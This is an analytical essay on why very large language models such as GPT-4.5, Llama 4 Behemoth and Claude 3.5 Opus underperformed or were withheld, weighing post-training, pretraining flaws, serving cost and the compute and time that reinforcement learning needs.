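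The long answers helped because reasoning training had taught the model to use them productively. But Ord's split shows that much of the cost comes after training, each time someone uses the model. In the MATH example, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens. At GPT-4.5's price, making a 1,000-token answer 30 times as long would have raised its cost from 15 cents to $4.50. At GPT-4o's price, the cost would have risen from 1 cent to 30 cents. The user would also have had to wait about 30 times as long.

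Some buyers would pay $4.50. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. By that measure, a long answer that replaces an hour of an engineer's work is cheap. But waiting several minutes for an answer to a simple question in ChatGPT is harder to justify, and a general-purpose product has to handle both kinds of request.

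Epoch AI accepts that serving costs may have influenced OpenAI, but notes that the company could have distilled a large model into a smaller one. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4.5 to reason, kept it for internal use and used its outputs to train a cheaper model for sale. McGrew said in the Sequoia Capital interview that the models answering most users' questions are distilled. High serving costs are therefore a good reason not to sell a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 widely, but a weaker reason not to make one. Even with distillation, OpenAI would still have had to pay for generating rollouts on the large model during training.

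OpenAI also got more benefit from its reinforcement learning by using the small model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared two curves that OpenAI had published for o1. Letting the model think 100 times as long raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the improvement. By this measure, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves the score about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

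That is a poor rate of return, but reinforcement learning started out very cheap. In Ord's example, it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3. Total training cost therefore rises by only about 9% from o1 to o3, while o3 needs a third as many tokens to do equally well. The saving recurs with every answer, so it is worth most on a model that, unlike GPT-4.5, a company can afford to offer to many people.

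In early 2025, reasoning training could improve a small model at low cost, but this advantage was temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Ord thinks xAI had already reached that point with Grok 4, so another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the total training cost by 5.5.

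### The argument over GPT-4.5's potential

In the comments on Ord's forum post *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Noah Birnbaum quoted an argument about GPT-4.5 by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware. Nesov had made the argument before GPT-5 came out. He thought GPT-4.5 was very impressive compared with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and that people had not yet seen what it could do because it was not a reasoning model and probably lacked polish.

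Nesov also had a hardware explanation for the missing reasoning stage. He estimated the most efficient size for a model trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 120 training tokens for each active parameter:

6 × N × 120N = 5 × 10²⁶, so N ≈ 830 billion active parameters

With eight total parameters for every active one, the model has about 7 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, they fill 7 terabytes of memory. The best widely available Nvidia servers had 1.5 terabytes each, so the model would have to be split across at least five. Newer racks, which were only starting to arrive in large numbers, had 13.7 terabytes and could hold the whole model. Nesov's inputs are guesses, although his total is at the top of the range Lambert suggested. He thought GPT-5 might be this large reasoning model, which now looks unlikely.

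Ord doubted that GPT-4.5 had been fine, pointing to leaks about disappointment inside OpenAI and to how quickly the company shelved the model. He argued that GPT-4 had improved after its release because of better post-training. If OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 the same improvements, he reasoned, then ten times the compute had added little. Otherwise, the company must have thought its most expensive model ever was not worth the effort. If a reasoning version would have been too costly or too slow, Ord saw that as a serious flaw in building larger models.

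His argument is weaker on the second possibility. OpenAI's choice shows how it ranked GPT-4.5 against its other projects in 2025, and a good model could still rank below them. Peter made this point in reply, arguing that reinforcement learning on smaller models was producing gains and had received much less investment, so he saw no reason for OpenAI to spend its next dollar elsewhere. Nesov's figures suggest that better hardware would reduce the problems of cost and speed, but those problems were still real for a company choosing its next product in early 2025.

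Ord also offered an explanation unrelated to post-training. He had no reason to think that GPT-4.5's error in predicting text was off trend, but he doubted that lower error was still making models as useful as before. A model trained on Wikipedia and endless nursery rhymes would keep getting better at predicting nursery rhymes, and few users would benefit. He suspects that something similar happens once a model has learned from most books and developers start adding more Reddit comments. GPT-4.5's large gain in factual recall shows that the extra pretraining taught it something. Nobody outside OpenAI could test whether reasoning training might have made that knowledge more useful.

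Sharmake, another commenter, attributed the disappointment to the small increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which Sharmake estimated at about 15-fold, far short of the 100-fold jumps that had impressed people before.

### Did the reasoning models all use GPT-4o's base?

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that OpenAI had used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so all its gains over 18 months came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If these models did all share one base, they would be the best available evidence of what post-training can do.

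The claim is fairly safe for o1, since Epoch AI also considers GPT-4o its likely predecessor. Epoch AI thinks o3 may have started from GPT-4.1, but that may be compatible with the claim. An OpenAI developer said in a 2025 interview that the full-sized GPT-4.1 came from an older pretrained model with new post-training and new mid-training, a stage that continues pretraining on selected data. She did not name the older model, but it was probably GPT-4o's base.

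It is less certain that GPT-5 reused an older base model. It came out 15 months after GPT-4o, which gave OpenAI plenty of time to pretrain a replacement. Even at the same size, a new base could have been cheaper to run on long texts. GPT-5's scores without reasoning were close to GPT-4.1's, but this is weak evidence that they share a base, because OpenAI could have designed a new base to perform as well as the old one. Two models can also have the same size and design but come from different pretraining runs.

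If Kourabi and Patel are right, GPT-4o's base model, like DeepSeek-V3's, could support far more ability than its first chat model showed, and the same may be true of GPT-4.5's base model. New mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, would complicate the comparison because some of the improvement would come from it. If GPT-5 had a new base model, some of its lead over GPT-4.5 came from better pretraining, and post-training explains less of that lead.

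A shared base would also be a problem for the post-training explanation, because a company spending billions of dollars a year on research compute would normally replace its base model within 18 months. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI has since "fixed their pretraining problems", while Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pretraining runs. If those problems affected GPT-4.5, its base may have been flawed, and reasoning training might have improved it less than it improved GPT-4o's base. But Kourabi and Patel do not connect the problems to GPT-4.5, and Chen had said at its launch that the model matched OpenAI's projections.

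Another reason for caution is their estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it. That model was still among the best of its time, so a small amount of post-training compute does not by itself make a large model disappointing. How the compute is used also matters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the reasoning training that GPT-4.5 lacked.

Chen has continued to defend pretraining. The description of Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), a June interview, says the topics include why pretraining "is not dead" and why reasoning became one of OpenAI's biggest bets. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it ever tried reasoning training on GPT-4.5's base model, or what happened if it did.

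## Does the explanation fit Llama 4 Behemoth and Claude 3.5 Opus?

Meta put Llama 4 Behemoth through large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-4.5. Meta described Behemoth's post-training in April 2025 but never released the model. Anthropic released neither Claude 3.5 Opus nor a technical account of it. People disagree about which stage of training was at fault for Behemoth, and about whether Claude 3.5 Opus was weak at all.

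### How much better should Behemoth have been?

Behemoth was huge in total parameters but not in training compute. It has about five times as many total parameters as Llama 3 405B, Meta's previous largest model, but uses fewer for each token (288 billion against 405 billion). Its pretraining took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is only 30% to 40% more than Llama 3 405B, depending on how one rounds the inputs, and about a fifth of Chow's figure for GPT-4.5. Meta reported using 32,000 processors at 390 trillion operations per second each, which implies a fairly short run:

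5.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (32,000 × 3.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or about 48 days

Meta said a mixture-of-experts design gives a better model for the same training compute, so Behemoth should have beaten Llama 3 405B by more than these figures imply. Even so, anyone who judged it by its two trillion parameters would have expected too much, and that part of the disappointment can be explained without any fault in post-training.

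Meta also claimed that Behemoth, while still in training, beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. If that is true, Behemoth did very well for its compute. But Meta claimed state-of-the-art results only among non-reasoning models, and nobody outside the company could check them.

### How Meta changed its post-training

For Llama 4, Meta used light SFT, then reinforcement learning, then light direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Meta wrote that it had to rework the recipe for Behemoth, "starting from the scale of data".

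Meta removed 95% of the SFT data for Behemoth, compared with 50% for smaller models. If it had removed only 50% for Behemoth, it would have kept ten times as much.

Meta explained such cuts when it described Maverick, a Llama 4 model with 17 billion active parameters, saying that too much SFT or DPO can "over-constrain" a model and limit its exploration during reinforcement learning. A model that has imitated many similar answers tends to make similar attempts at a problem, and it learns nothing when the attempts all fail or all succeed. For Maverick, Meta used other Llama models to label the easy examples, then dropped those examples. Meta mentioned only quality and efficiency as reasons for Behemoth's larger cut. Perhaps more of the examples are easy for a stronger model, or it already writes better answers than many of them contain.

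Meta then chose problems by difficulty, using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, then for 16 attempts:

pass@16 = 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

A problem the model rarely solves in a single try therefore still gives it a correct attempt to learn from more than half the time. If the model solves a problem 99.9% of the time, 16 attempts will include a wrong one less than 2% of the time. Meta measured pass@k on the model in training, picked hard prompts and made them harder as training went on. A strong model solves more problems from the start, so a set that suits a small model may contain many problems that a large one learns nothing from.

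During training, Meta also dropped prompts on which every attempt had zero advantage. If 60 of the 100 prompts in a batch have zero advantage, the model learns from only 40. Filtering out the other 60 lets the developer replace them with useful ones. Each batch mixed prompts from several skills. Meta also varied the system instructions, the standing directions a developer gives a model, so that Behemoth would keep following instructions while it improved at mathematics and code. Training can produce a model that reasons well but follows instructions poorly, as it did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

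The last change was to the software. Reinforcement learning often uses several models at once, such as the model in training and another that scores its answers. Meta's old system kept them all in memory on the same processors. At one byte per parameter, two trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, the entire memory of 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and training needs much more. The new system put the models on separate processors and divided the hardware based on each model's speed. It was also asynchronous, so it could generate new attempts while it updated the model. Meta reported roughly ten times the training efficiency of "previous generations", but did not say exactly what it was comparing.

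This account weakens the simplest version of the post-training explanation, in which the large models lacked a reasoning stage. Meta trained Behemoth with reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning and code, and reported significant improvements from it. That training may still have been incomplete. Meta classed Behemoth as a non-reasoning model, so it had probably not learned to write long chains of thought as o1 and R1 do.

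Nobody outside Meta can judge whether Behemoth received too little reinforcement learning, because Meta published neither the compute nor the number of rollouts. The version of the explanation that blames a bad post-training recipe has the most support. Meta had a technique called MetaP for setting learning rates and similar choices in pretraining, and found that the settings carried over well between model sizes. It described nothing equivalent for post-training, where settings for smaller models had clearly not carried over. But Meta presented its post-training problems as solved, so its account is good evidence that Behemoth was difficult to post-train, and much weaker evidence that the recipe was still bad when Meta gave up on the model.

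### Could the fault lie in pretraining?

Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, blamed Behemoth's failure mainly on decisions Meta made before post-training began. One was to use chunked attention. Attention lets a model use earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In ordinary attention, each token can draw on all the tokens before it, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Chunked attention divides the text into blocks, and a token can draw only on earlier tokens in its own block.

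Suppose a block holds 8,000 tokens and a chain of thought runs to 32,000. Ordinary attention compares about 512 million pairs of tokens, while four separate blocks need only 128 million. But if the model works out at token 7,900 that x = 7 and needs the value at token 8,100, the later token can't attend to the earlier one because they are in different blocks, although they are only 200 tokens apart. With a sliding window, another common way to reduce computation, each token could attend to the 8,000 before it, so token 8,100 could use the value. Behemoth also had some layers with ordinary attention that could carry information between blocks, but Patel and colleagues think there were too few.

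A flaw like this could easily be mistaken for a failure of post-training. Factual questions and short mathematics problems fit inside one block, so the base model would seem to work well. Once reasoning training began to produce answers longer than a block, more of the long attempts would fail. Reinforcement learning would then make long attempts less likely, and progress would stall. Engineers would see a model with good knowledge and poor reasoning, which underdeveloped post-training would also produce. Better data or a different learning rate might help a little, but the architecture would still limit the model.

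Meta could have tested for the flaw by checking whether accuracy fell when an answer crossed from one block to the next. Patel and colleagues believe Meta lacked the long-text tests to notice the problem. But their argument depends on Behemoth writing answers long enough for the blocks to matter. If Meta mostly trained Behemoth to answer directly, chunked attention would better explain why it was a poor starting point for a reasoning model than why it did poorly as a chat model.

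They also blame the way Behemoth assigned tokens to experts. Most mixture-of-experts models use token choice, in which the software picks the best K experts for each token. Some experts then become too popular and others get little training. Expert choice does the reverse and picks the best N tokens for each expert, where

N = K × number of tokens ÷ number of experts

With 128,000 tokens in a training pass, 16 experts and K = 1, every expert gets exactly 8,000 tokens. This balances the work, but several experts may process one token while no expert processes another. It also suits training much better than use, because a model produces one token at a time when answering, so each expert has only a few tokens to choose from. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta switched from expert choice to token choice partway through pretraining. Developers who start with expert choice often do this,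 but the switch left Behemoth meaningfully worse than a model trained on token choice throughout.

They write that Meta also switched its data during the run from public collections of web pages to pages from its own crawler, and had trouble cleaning the new data and removing duplicates. They also criticise Meta's management, saying that teams pursued competing ideas, nobody had the authority to choose among them, and some design choices went into the model without separate tests. For comparison, they describe a mistake during GPT-4.5's training. OpenAI was testing the model on its internal code, and found partway through that some of the code was copied from public sources, so the model had partly memorised what it seemed to have worked out. If that is right, the test text that GPT-4.5's team liked best overlapped with the training data more than the team had thought.

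Patel and colleagues introduce their list of causes with "we believe" and name no sources. They also put Behemoth's training data at three to four times Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, or 45 to 60 trillion, which fits poorly with Meta's figure of more than 30 trillion. Still, the claims about attention and routing are specific, and the mechanisms make sense.

Their account doesn't rule out weak post-training either, since they describe Meta as "very far behind" on reinforcement learning and internal testing. In their December 2024 article, Patel and colleagues wrote that Meta had used DPO instead of RLHF for Llama 3 and learned later than its rivals that DPO scales less well. Meta had also only just started using models to judge training data in production, a year or two after OpenAI and Anthropic. A team with that history might well have struggled to post-train a model of Behemoth's size,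 even if the base model was sound.

The smaller Llama 4 models are another reason to consider causes other than size. Critics widely panned Llama 4 as a dud (Fortune, 2026), and the models they could use, Maverick and Scout, each have only 17 billion active parameters. The difficulty of post-training a two-trillion-parameter model can't directly explain why those two disappointed. Weak data or inexperience with reinforcement learning could affect models of any size.

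Meta also used Behemoth as a teacher when pretraining Maverick. It trained Maverick on both the actual next token and the probabilities Behemoth gave to possible next tokens. Patel and colleagues argue that this let the smaller models avoid some of Behemoth's design flaws but limited them to what Behemoth had learned. If so, the limit came from Behemoth's pretraining, and better post-training of Behemoth would have done little to raise it.

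### How Meta abandoned the model

Behemoth became notorious for missing internal release targets. Meta never publicly committed to a date, as Nusca points out. Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Meta had originally planned to release Behemoth in April, at its first AI developer conference. By May, engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and staff doubted that it was enough of an advance to release. Senior executives blamed the team that built Llama 4, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Nusca summarises.

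By then Meta was probably working mostly on post-training. Behemoth had already taught Maverick during pretraining, and Meta's April announcement described Behemoth's reinforcement learning as already done. The reports therefore suggest that progress stopped during post-training. They don't show why, and the chunked-attention theory also predicts trouble at that stage.

In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of underwhelming internal results. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, which relays the report, adds that testing stopped when Meta launched its new Superintelligence Lab. Senior members of the lab were discussing a closed model instead. A Meta spokesperson said the company still planned to release leading open models, but that it had not always released everything it developed.

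Meta's next model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Meta described it as part of "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts" (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Fortune reported that Muse Spark was competitive with leading models on many tasks in Meta's own tests.

If Meta had thought Behemoth was an excellent base model with fixable post-training, it would have had a strong reason to redo the post-training. Its decision to start over is mild evidence that the base was not worth saving. But Meta had hired new leaders at great expense, and they might have preferred their own design anyway. Muse Spark's better results show that Meta could recover with new people and a new model, but they don't show what those people could have done with Behemoth.

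### Was Claude 3.5 Opus weak or too expensive?

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but not by as much as it should have been given its size and the cost of building and running it. In the story, which TechCentral republished, Bloomberg attributed this assessment to one unnamed person and did not specify which stage of training was responsible for the shortfall.

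OpenAI had already spent months on post-training for Orion, the model that became GPT-4.5, without reaching the quality it wanted for a release. Two people partly blamed a shortage of coding data for Orion's poor answers to unfamiliar coding questions. This makes it less likely that OpenAI simply neglected post-training, though months of RLHF would not have replaced reasoning training.

A month later, Patel and colleagues contradicted the report about Anthropic. They claimed that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should and that Anthropic had used it to improve the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. A large model can write many solutions to a problem, and the developer can then use those that pass a test for the smaller model's SFT. It can also judge the smaller model's answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. A better large model should do both better, and customers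 then get its abilities at the smaller model's price.

Anthropic's prices were $75 per million output tokens for Opus and $15 for Sonnet. If Claude 3.5 Opus had been priced like its predecessor, 10 billion tokens of training data written by it would have cost $750,000 at list price. Anthropic's own cost would have been lower, and it would have paid only once. Customers who chose Opus over Sonnet would have paid an extra $60 per million tokens, which adds up to the same $750,000 after 12.5 billion tokens. If training on Opus's output can give Sonnet most of Opus's knowledge, few customers have a reason to keep paying the difference.

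On this account, Claude 3.5 Opus had no problem that better post-training could have fixed. Anthropic no longer needed to sell it because post-training could transfer enough of its ability to a cheaper model.

Understanding AI pointed out that the two stories are compatible. In both, Anthropic finished the model and then decided not to release it, and a model can be useful for training other models even if it isn't impressive as a product. OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for the strongest version of o1, so some customers would evidently pay a lot for a clear improvement. On that view, Claude 3.5 Opus was probably better than Sonnet, but not by enough to justify five times the price.

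### What Anthropic's chief executive said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, discussed the delay in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Asked what took the time between Claude 3 Opus and 3.5 Opus, he listed the stages of building any model. He said that pretraining takes months, and that post-training was growing, was "less of an exact science" and often takes effort to get right. Safety testing and preparing the model for customers follow. He added that "the plan is still to have a Claude 3.5 Opus".

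His remark about post-training comes closest to supporting the explanation, but he was speaking generally and did not say that post-training had delayed Opus. He also mentioned that preference data collected on old models works somewhat less well for new ones. A developer that reuses such data for a larger model would lose some quality, which is one modest way post-training could fail to keep up with model size.

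In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei denied that a larger or more expensive model had played a part "in any way" in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* interpreted this as a denial that Anthropic had used synthetic data from Opus. If Anthropic did not use such data, the central part of Patel and colleagues' account is wrong.

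Amodei's denial may apply only to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June. He also wrote that Sonnet's training had taken place 9 to 12 months earlier. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Willison, 2025) dates that to between January and April 2024, which fits the June version. Patel and colleagues were writing about the October version, and Amodei had said in the interview that its improvements came from both pretraining and post-training. However, "in any way" is strong language, and the October version was the one people were using when he wrote, so it is also reasonable to read the denial as covering that version.

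In the same essay, Amodei also wrote that AI companies sometimes use their spare chips on bigger models that are unfinished or that took "more than one try to get right". He named no model, and was writing about DeepSeek and American companies in general. If he had Claude 3.5 Opus in mind, the remark would support Bloomberg's report of difficulties, but a second try could mean new pretraining as easily as new post-training.

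Amodei's account of progress also shows how a large model can perform as well as the trend predicts and still not be worth selling. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. At that rate, spending five times as much would add about 14 percentage points. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of a given level of performance fourfold each year, so a model with a fifth of the budget would catch up in about 14 months. Anthropic's smaller models were improving even faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus about three months after Opus came out.

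The lack of a reasoning stage does little to explain why Anthropic withheld Claude 3.5 Opus. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only in September 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no reasoning stage either. If both Claude models lacked one, its absence can't explain why Opus improved too little on Sonnet. A poor post-training recipe for Opus could explain that, but no source reports one.

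### How firm is the evidence?

The table separates what the companies said themselves from what journalists heard from unnamed people and what outside analysts claimed.

| Kind of evidence | Llama 4 Behemoth | Claude 3.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| First-hand | Size, amount of data, changes to post-training, use as a teacher | Plan to release it, and a denial that a larger model helped to train Sonnet |
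| Reported from unnamed people | Missed internal dates, weak results, end of testing | Smaller improvement than its size and cost justified |
| Claimed or inferred by outsiders | Harm from chunked attention, routing, data and management | Good scaling, use in improving Sonnet, decision based on cost |
| Not public | Base-model scores, amount of reinforcement learning, results on long reasoning | Size, training compute, any scores |

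Behemoth supports the post-training explanation better than Claude 3.5 Opus does, because Meta wrote that its recipe for smaller models did not work at full size. Blaming the model's failure on this is still an inference, and flawed pretraining explains the same reports at least as well. A mixture of the two seems most likely, because Patel and colleagues found fault with both Meta's base model and its reinforcement learning.

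There is almost no support for the explanation in the case of Claude 3.5 Opus. The only report that the model was weak comes from one unnamed person, who did not connect the weakness to post-training. The main rival account is that Anthropic held back a good model because a cheaper one could handle most of the same tasks.

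## What does reinforcement learning cost on a very large model?

OpenAI and Meta have not said what reinforcement learning costs on models the size of GPT-4.5 or Behemoth. Developers of smaller models have published enough detail for a rough estimate, which suggests that one run on a very large model costs a few million dollars, far less than pretraining. Finding settings that work costs much more than a single run, because developers need many attempts and each can take weeks.

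### One training step

Reasoning training repeats the same step many times. In each step, the model writes rollouts for a batch of problems, a checking program scores them, and the training software updates the model's weights, then copies the new weights to the machines that generate text.

If each stage waits for the one before, the total time is the sum over all steps of four parts, as Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, set out:

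time per step = generating + scoring + updating + copying weights

The number of training steps needed depends on the quality of the rollouts. A faster method of generating them can therefore make training take longer overall if the model learns less from each batch.

Scoring can take almost no time. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to teach small models to reason in Cantonese, it took 0.003 hours over 150 steps of the first reinforcement learning stage. Scoring agent tasks takes far more computation, because the software has to run the model's code or let it use a browser. *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, reports that the start-up Prime Intellect ran over 4,000 isolated test environments at once for coding problems alone. But a software test takes the same computation whether a small or a large model wrote the code, so model size mainly affects the other three parts.

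### Why generation takes the most time

In *Seer*, Qin, He and colleagues (2025) measured how reinforcement learning time was divided for Kimi K2, a model with more than a trillion total parameters. Generating rollouts took 87% of the time, updating the model 10% and copying the weights 3%. For two smaller models, generation took 84% and 63%. Generation's share depends on the length of the answers. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on ordinary requests and 58% on requests that needed longer reasoning. Earlier studies they cite found between 70% and over 90%.

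Generation is slow because each token depends on the ones before it. The model has to write them one at a time, and the chips must read its weights from memory again for each one. An update can process an answer's tokens in parallel because the whole answer already exists.

When a model generates a single answer, reading the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic. According to NVIDIA's *DGX GB200*, a rack of 72 chips can read 576 terabytes a second and do 360 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. Each chip can therefore read 8 terabytes and do 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If each parameter is one byte, generating a single answer takes only two operations per byte read, so the chip uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

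Developers get around this by generating many answers at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Keeping a chip fully busy takes about 310 simultaneous answers. A mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token needs about 2,500, because each answer uses only an eighth of the weights the chip reads.

Long answers make such large batches hard to achieve. The model keeps attention values for every earlier token in memory to avoid recomputing them. Qin and colleagues found that the cached values for a single long answer grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes. When memory fills up, the software must either generate fewer answers at once or drop some cached values and recompute them later.

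Answers also finish at very different times. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that in one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, half of the answers finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took 88. The chips therefore spent about two-thirds of that time on the last 1% of answers.

### A worked example

Take a model with N = 300 billion active parameters, about the same as Behemoth. In each step, it gets 512 prompts and writes 16 rollouts of 16,000 tokens for each one:

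512 × 16 × 16,000 ≈ 131 million tokens

Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it about 6N. Assume each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of the best chips in wide use in 2024, and that it reaches 5% of this speed during generation and 35% during updates.

- Generation: 131 million × 2N ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 437 chip-hours
- Updates: 131 million × 6N ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 187 chip-hours

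One step takes about 620 chip-hours in total. Generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but 70% of the chip time. At $2 per chip-hour, one step costs about $1,250 and 1,000 steps cost $1.25 million. For a model with 30 billion active parameters, 1,000 steps would cost a tenth as much, or about $125,000.

If GPT-4.5 has 600 billion active parameters, as Lambert guesses, one reinforcement learning run would cost $2.5 million. That is just over 1% of the $200 million that Epoch AI estimates for the model's pretraining. The price of one run is therefore a poor explanation for why GPT-4.5 had no reasoning stage.

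The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, especially answer length and generation efficiency. The table shows how the cost changes for the model with 300 billion active parameters.

| Assumption changed | Chip-hours per step | 1,000 steps | Twenty such runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | $1.25 million | $25 million |
| Generation at 10% of top speed | 410 | $0.8 million | $16 million |
| Generation at 1% of top speed | 2,370 | $4.7 million | $95 million |
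| 64,000 tokens per answer | 2,500 | $5 million | $100 million |
| 64,000 tokens and 1% of top speed | 9,490 | $19 million | $380 million |

More rollouts per prompt would also raise the cost in proportion. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) gives a range from a few to hundreds per prompt.

### Comparison with real runs

Prime Intellect published enough about INTELLECT-3 to test this method. The model has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. The company trained it from GLM-4.5-Air, a base model by the Chinese developer Z.ai, using SFT and then reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement learning step used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and allowed up to 65,536 tokens per rollout. A step took about 1,500 seconds on 480 Nvidia H200 chips, or about 200 chip-hours.

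The method above gives only 51 chip-hours, even if every rollout reached the maximum length. The real run therefore used at least four times as many chip-hours as estimated, although an H200 has about the same top speed as the chip in the example. One reason is that the 2N and 6N rules ignore the extra work of attending to long texts, which is relatively large for a model with few active parameters. The software also threw away some rollouts, such as those for problems the model always or never solved, and had to wait for external tools.

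The published training curves run to about 600 steps, which comes to 120,000 chip-hours, or $240,000 at $2 an hour. If the cost grows in proportion to active parameters, the same run would cost $6 million on a model with 300 billion active parameters. Scaling DeepSeek's 147,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero and R1 the same way gives $2.4 million. These runs differed in length and type of problem, but they suggest that the $1.25 million in the example is too low by a factor of two to five.

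Even $6 million is small next to the cost of pretraining Behemoth, which would have been about $83 million at the example's prices and 35% of top speed.

### Trial runs and waiting time

Developers rarely get a reinforcement learning run right on the first attempt. *CantoneseLLM v2* used 1,697 chip-hours for its main reinforcement learning stage and another 775 on failed attempts to train the larger of its two models. Prime Intellect spent two months on INTELLECT-3 with 512 chips, or about 740,000 chip-hours if it used them continuously. The 600 steps of reinforcement learning took about a sixth of that. The rest went to experiments and to SFT on a lot of data.

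Research on training recipes takes even more compute. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) compares ways to combine SFT and reinforcement learning on models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each reinforcement learning run took up to five days on eight chips, or 960 chip-hours. The whole project used over a million chip-hours, as much as a thousand of the longest runs. Repeating the project on a model with 300 billion active parameters would take at least 25 times as much compute.

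Twenty full-length trials of the worked example would cost $25 million, or $120 million at INTELLECT-3's efficiency. The lower figure is less than a third of the estimated cost of Behemoth's pretraining, and the higher one is well above it. Even $120 million would have been only 2.4% of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 research compute budget, so OpenAI could have afforded the trials, though a smaller company might not be able to.

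Time was probably a more serious limit. On 1,000 chips, each step of the worked example takes about 37 minutes, so 1,000 steps take 26 days. The model with 30 billion active parameters could finish in under three days. A team that waits for each trial's result before choosing the next would need 17 months to run twenty trials on the large model and about seven weeks on the small one.

The team could run several trials at once, or stop the bad ones early. It could also use more chips for each trial, but that stops helping once the time needed to generate the longest answer limits how fast a step can finish. Slow steps are common even with fairly small models. *SortedRL* (2026) puts generation at 15 to 20 minutes per step for a model with 32 billion parameters, so generation alone would take 10 to 14 days for 1,000 steps.

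Agent tasks take even longer. Patel and AJ write that tasks where a model operates a computer often last several hours. If every training step had to wait three hours for the slowest attempt, 1,000 steps would take 125 days, however many chips the company owned.

These figures support Epoch AI's argument that OpenAI could improve a small model faster than a large one. They also make it plausible that a developer would release a large model before finding a good way to post-train it. They don't show that OpenAI or Meta ran out of time.

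### Which models fit on the hardware?

Nesov's hardware explanation for GPT-4.5's missing reasoning stage relies on two memory figures that are slightly too high. NVIDIA's *DGX B200* lists 1.44 terabytes for the standard eight-chip server, compared with Nesov's 1.5, and NVIDIA's *Grace Blackwell GB200* lists 13.4 terabytes for the newer GB200 NVL72 rack, compared with his 13.7. A later version of the rack has 20 terabytes, according to NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72*.

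The table shows roughly how many parameters each system can hold if a third of its memory stays free for cached attention values.

| System | Memory | Total parameters at one byte each | At half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 server, 8 chips | 1.44 TB | 1 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| GB200 rack, 72 chips | 13.4 TB | 9 trillion | 18 trillion |
| GB300 rack, 72 chips | 20 TB | 13 trillion | 27 trillion |

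If GPT-4.5 took up 7 terabytes, as Nesov guessed, five servers would have only 0.2 terabytes left for cached values. If a long answer needs 10 gigabytes, only 20 would fit at once, far below the 2,500 needed to keep the chips busy. In practice, OpenAI would have needed at least six servers, which could hold about 160 answers. A single rack could hold about 640.

The rack has about as much memory per chip as the server, and its main advantage is faster communication between chips. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives a bandwidth of 900 gigabytes a second in each direction between a chip and the others in its rack. The network card that connects each chip to other racks carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, which is 18 times slower. Speed matters for mixture-of-experts models because different chips hold different experts, and the software must send data between them repeatedly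 for each token.

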